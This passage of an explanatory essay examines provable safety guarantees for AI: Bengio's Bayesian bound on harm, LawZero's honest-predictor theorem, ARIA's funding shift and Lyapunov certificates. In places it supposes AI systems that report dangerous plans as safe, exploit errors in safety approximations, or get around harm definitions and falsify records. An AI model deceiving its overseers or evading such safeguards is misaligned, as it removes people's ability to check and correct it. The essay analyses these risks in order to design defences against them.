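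Dickson's last objection is that nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, since it could contain a hidden defect or a back door. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to link the proof to the machine. She agrees that people would then have to trust the hardware.

### If an AI can plan a catastrophe, can a verifier predict it?

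Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough to plan in. So if AI systems can be that dangerous, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

The argument shows that the world can't be too chaotic for any useful prediction if an AI could reliably steer it towards disaster. But it doesn't show that a verifier could have the model it needs, for three reasons.

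An AI carrying out a plan can correct its mistakes along the way, but a verifier that has to approve the plan in advance can't. A plan with 100 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, succeeds only 0.6% of the time if a single failure ruins it. If the AI notices each failure and can retry that step once, with the same chance of success, the plan succeeds 78% of the time, even though the AI's predictions are no better than before.

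An attacker also needs to understand only the route it has chosen, while the verifier has to know about every route an attacker could take. And a limit on catastrophes has to exclude even unreliable plans, such as one with a 20% chance of killing millions of people.

Even if a dangerous AI contained an excellent model of the world, people might be unable to extract or understand it. They could ask the AI to write the model down, but they would have to trust or check what it wrote.

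Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, which is valuable. But an outcome constraint depends on far more such assumptions than an act constraint does.

### Bengio's bound on harm

A verifier may have many theories of how the world works without knowing which is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* how the verifier could still set an upper limit on the probability of harm. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence, one of whom is right. A majority vote could overrule that expert. If the committee instead acts on the estimate of its most pessimistic member, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate.

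Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method ignores those that the evidence has made very unlikely. It ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set, T, if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory above it. Write H for harm, x for the proposed action and its circumstances, and τ* for the true theory. Given the data so far, the bound is

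P(H | x, τ*) ≤ max P(H | x, τ), over all τ in T.

The inequality holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the prior probability of the true theory.

Suppose there are four theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Fraction of the running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
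| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

If α is 0.05, the plausible set contains A, B and C, and the ceiling on the chance of harm is 0.2. Averaging over all four theories would give only 0.028, so the ceiling is a more cautious estimate, about seven times as high.

The theorem usually requires even more caution. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million, and the designers want 99% confidence, α has to be below one in a hundred million. The set then includes theory D, and the ceiling rises to 0.9. A single far-fetched theory that predicts disaster could block a harmless action.

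The experiments show this trade-off in a simple game where an agent chose among ten actions, each with an unknown average reward, and the game "exploded" if a reward went over a threshold. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start, so the theorem's 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

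The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list. If every theory leaves out the way an action would kill people, even the most pessimistic one may predict no deaths. The bound also assumes that somebody can calculate the probabilities, but exact calculation is usually intractable, so they have to be approximated. An agent might learn to exploit the errors in those approximations, and Bengio and colleagues list preventing this as an open problem.

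Finally, someone has to define harm for the method. H can be any event that either happens or doesn't, including a breach of a physical limit, but the mathematics does not determine which event to choose. The grounding problem returns here, since one theory might define H as harm occurring and another as somebody recording harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data cannot separate them. If α is small enough, both stay in the plausible set. The safeguard could then block an attempt to falsify the records, provided that falsifying them counts as harm under the first theory.

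### LawZero's honest predictor

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a danger that the earlier bound left out. The AI estimating the risk might have aims of its own and report a dangerous plan as safe.

Scientist AI, a proposed system, only estimates how probable statements are. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training rewards it for fitting a fixed set of data, never for the effects of its predictions. A separate safeguard withholds an answer if giving it would raise the probability of harm too far above the probability with no answer. The designers decide how large an increase is too much, such as whether to allow an answer that triples the probability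 from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000.

The main theorem says that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. The paper describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

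For physical limits, this would remove one source of error and leave two others. An honest predictor can still be wrong because its data contain too little about a hazard. The theorem does not cover such mistakes, because it measures safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, which may differ from what is true. The designers must also still specify the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think an imperfect definition is enough for their purpose, because it affects only the safeguard and the predictor is not trying to get around it. However, an agent whose plans the predictor checks might well try to get around the definition. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats Scientist AI as one component, to be combined with independent verification and operational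 controls.

### Why ARIA changed course

Dalrymple's programme at ARIA was meant to test guarantees on real machines. It changed direction, but its stated reasons were not a judgment on those guarantees.

The first change came in November 2025, when Dalrymple told ARIA that he had expected to reject every team applying to develop specialised AI for the programme, because ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop the selection immediately, and they then stopped it. According to Ammann's May 2026 thesis, the £18 million set aside for that work went to verification tools instead.

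ARIA then cancelled a planned funding call for AI that controls physical systems. According to its programme page, the call was meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This made sense while developers might still have kept high-risk AI from the public. ARIA concluded that events had ruled this out, and moved the money towards cybersecurity, where the need was more urgent. Dalrymple had also noted that information technology projects produce results faster. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

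None of these reasons was that researchers had tried to write physical limits on harm and failed. ARIA said its conviction in the vision was unchanged, but cancelling the call removed funding for some of the best tests of that vision. The smaller projects already under way continued. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

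### Certificates for physical systems

The tools are still relevant to physical limits. Ammann's thesis gives a large role to certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a number that always falls as a system settles down. Suppose a heating controller reduces the gap between a room's temperature and its target by 20% every minute. The square of the gap is a Lyapunov function, since each minute it shrinks to 64% of its previous value. This proves, without simulating a whole winter, that a room that starts within 5 degrees of its target will stay within 5 degrees.

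Writing such a function by hand is impractical for a neural network that controls a power grid, but researchers can train a second network to serve as the function. A small, trusted program then checks that the second network has the required properties.

Verifying a large system requires a way to combine certificates for its parts. Capucci and Myers do this for Lyapunov functions, using assume-guarantee reasoning, in an April 2026 paper cited in Ammann's thesis. For example, two adjoining rooms might each be guaranteed to stay within 5 degrees of its target as long as the other does. If both start within that range, neither can be the first to leave it, so both stay within it even though each guarantee depends on the other. Methods like this could let engineers verify a national grid region by region.

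Better proof tools weaken Dickson's prediction that AI would help only once it was superintelligent. However, he expected AI to be useful for finding proofs, and thought modelling and specification were the main difficulty. The evidence that AI can help with those is weaker. Ammann's thesis cites an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program, which would have taken engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. This shows how fast AI can write software, but a model of a power grid or an epidemic also has to match the real grid or epidemic.

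The best physical precedent in the thesis has the same limitation. HACMS, an American military research programme, put formally verified software on a manned helicopter, and the verified components withstood sustained attempts to hack them. The engineers had shown that attackers could not break those components in the ways the specification covered, but not that the helicopter could not crash. Similarly, the certificate for the heated room holds only while the controller closes the gap by 20% a minute, which it may stop doing when somebody opens a window.
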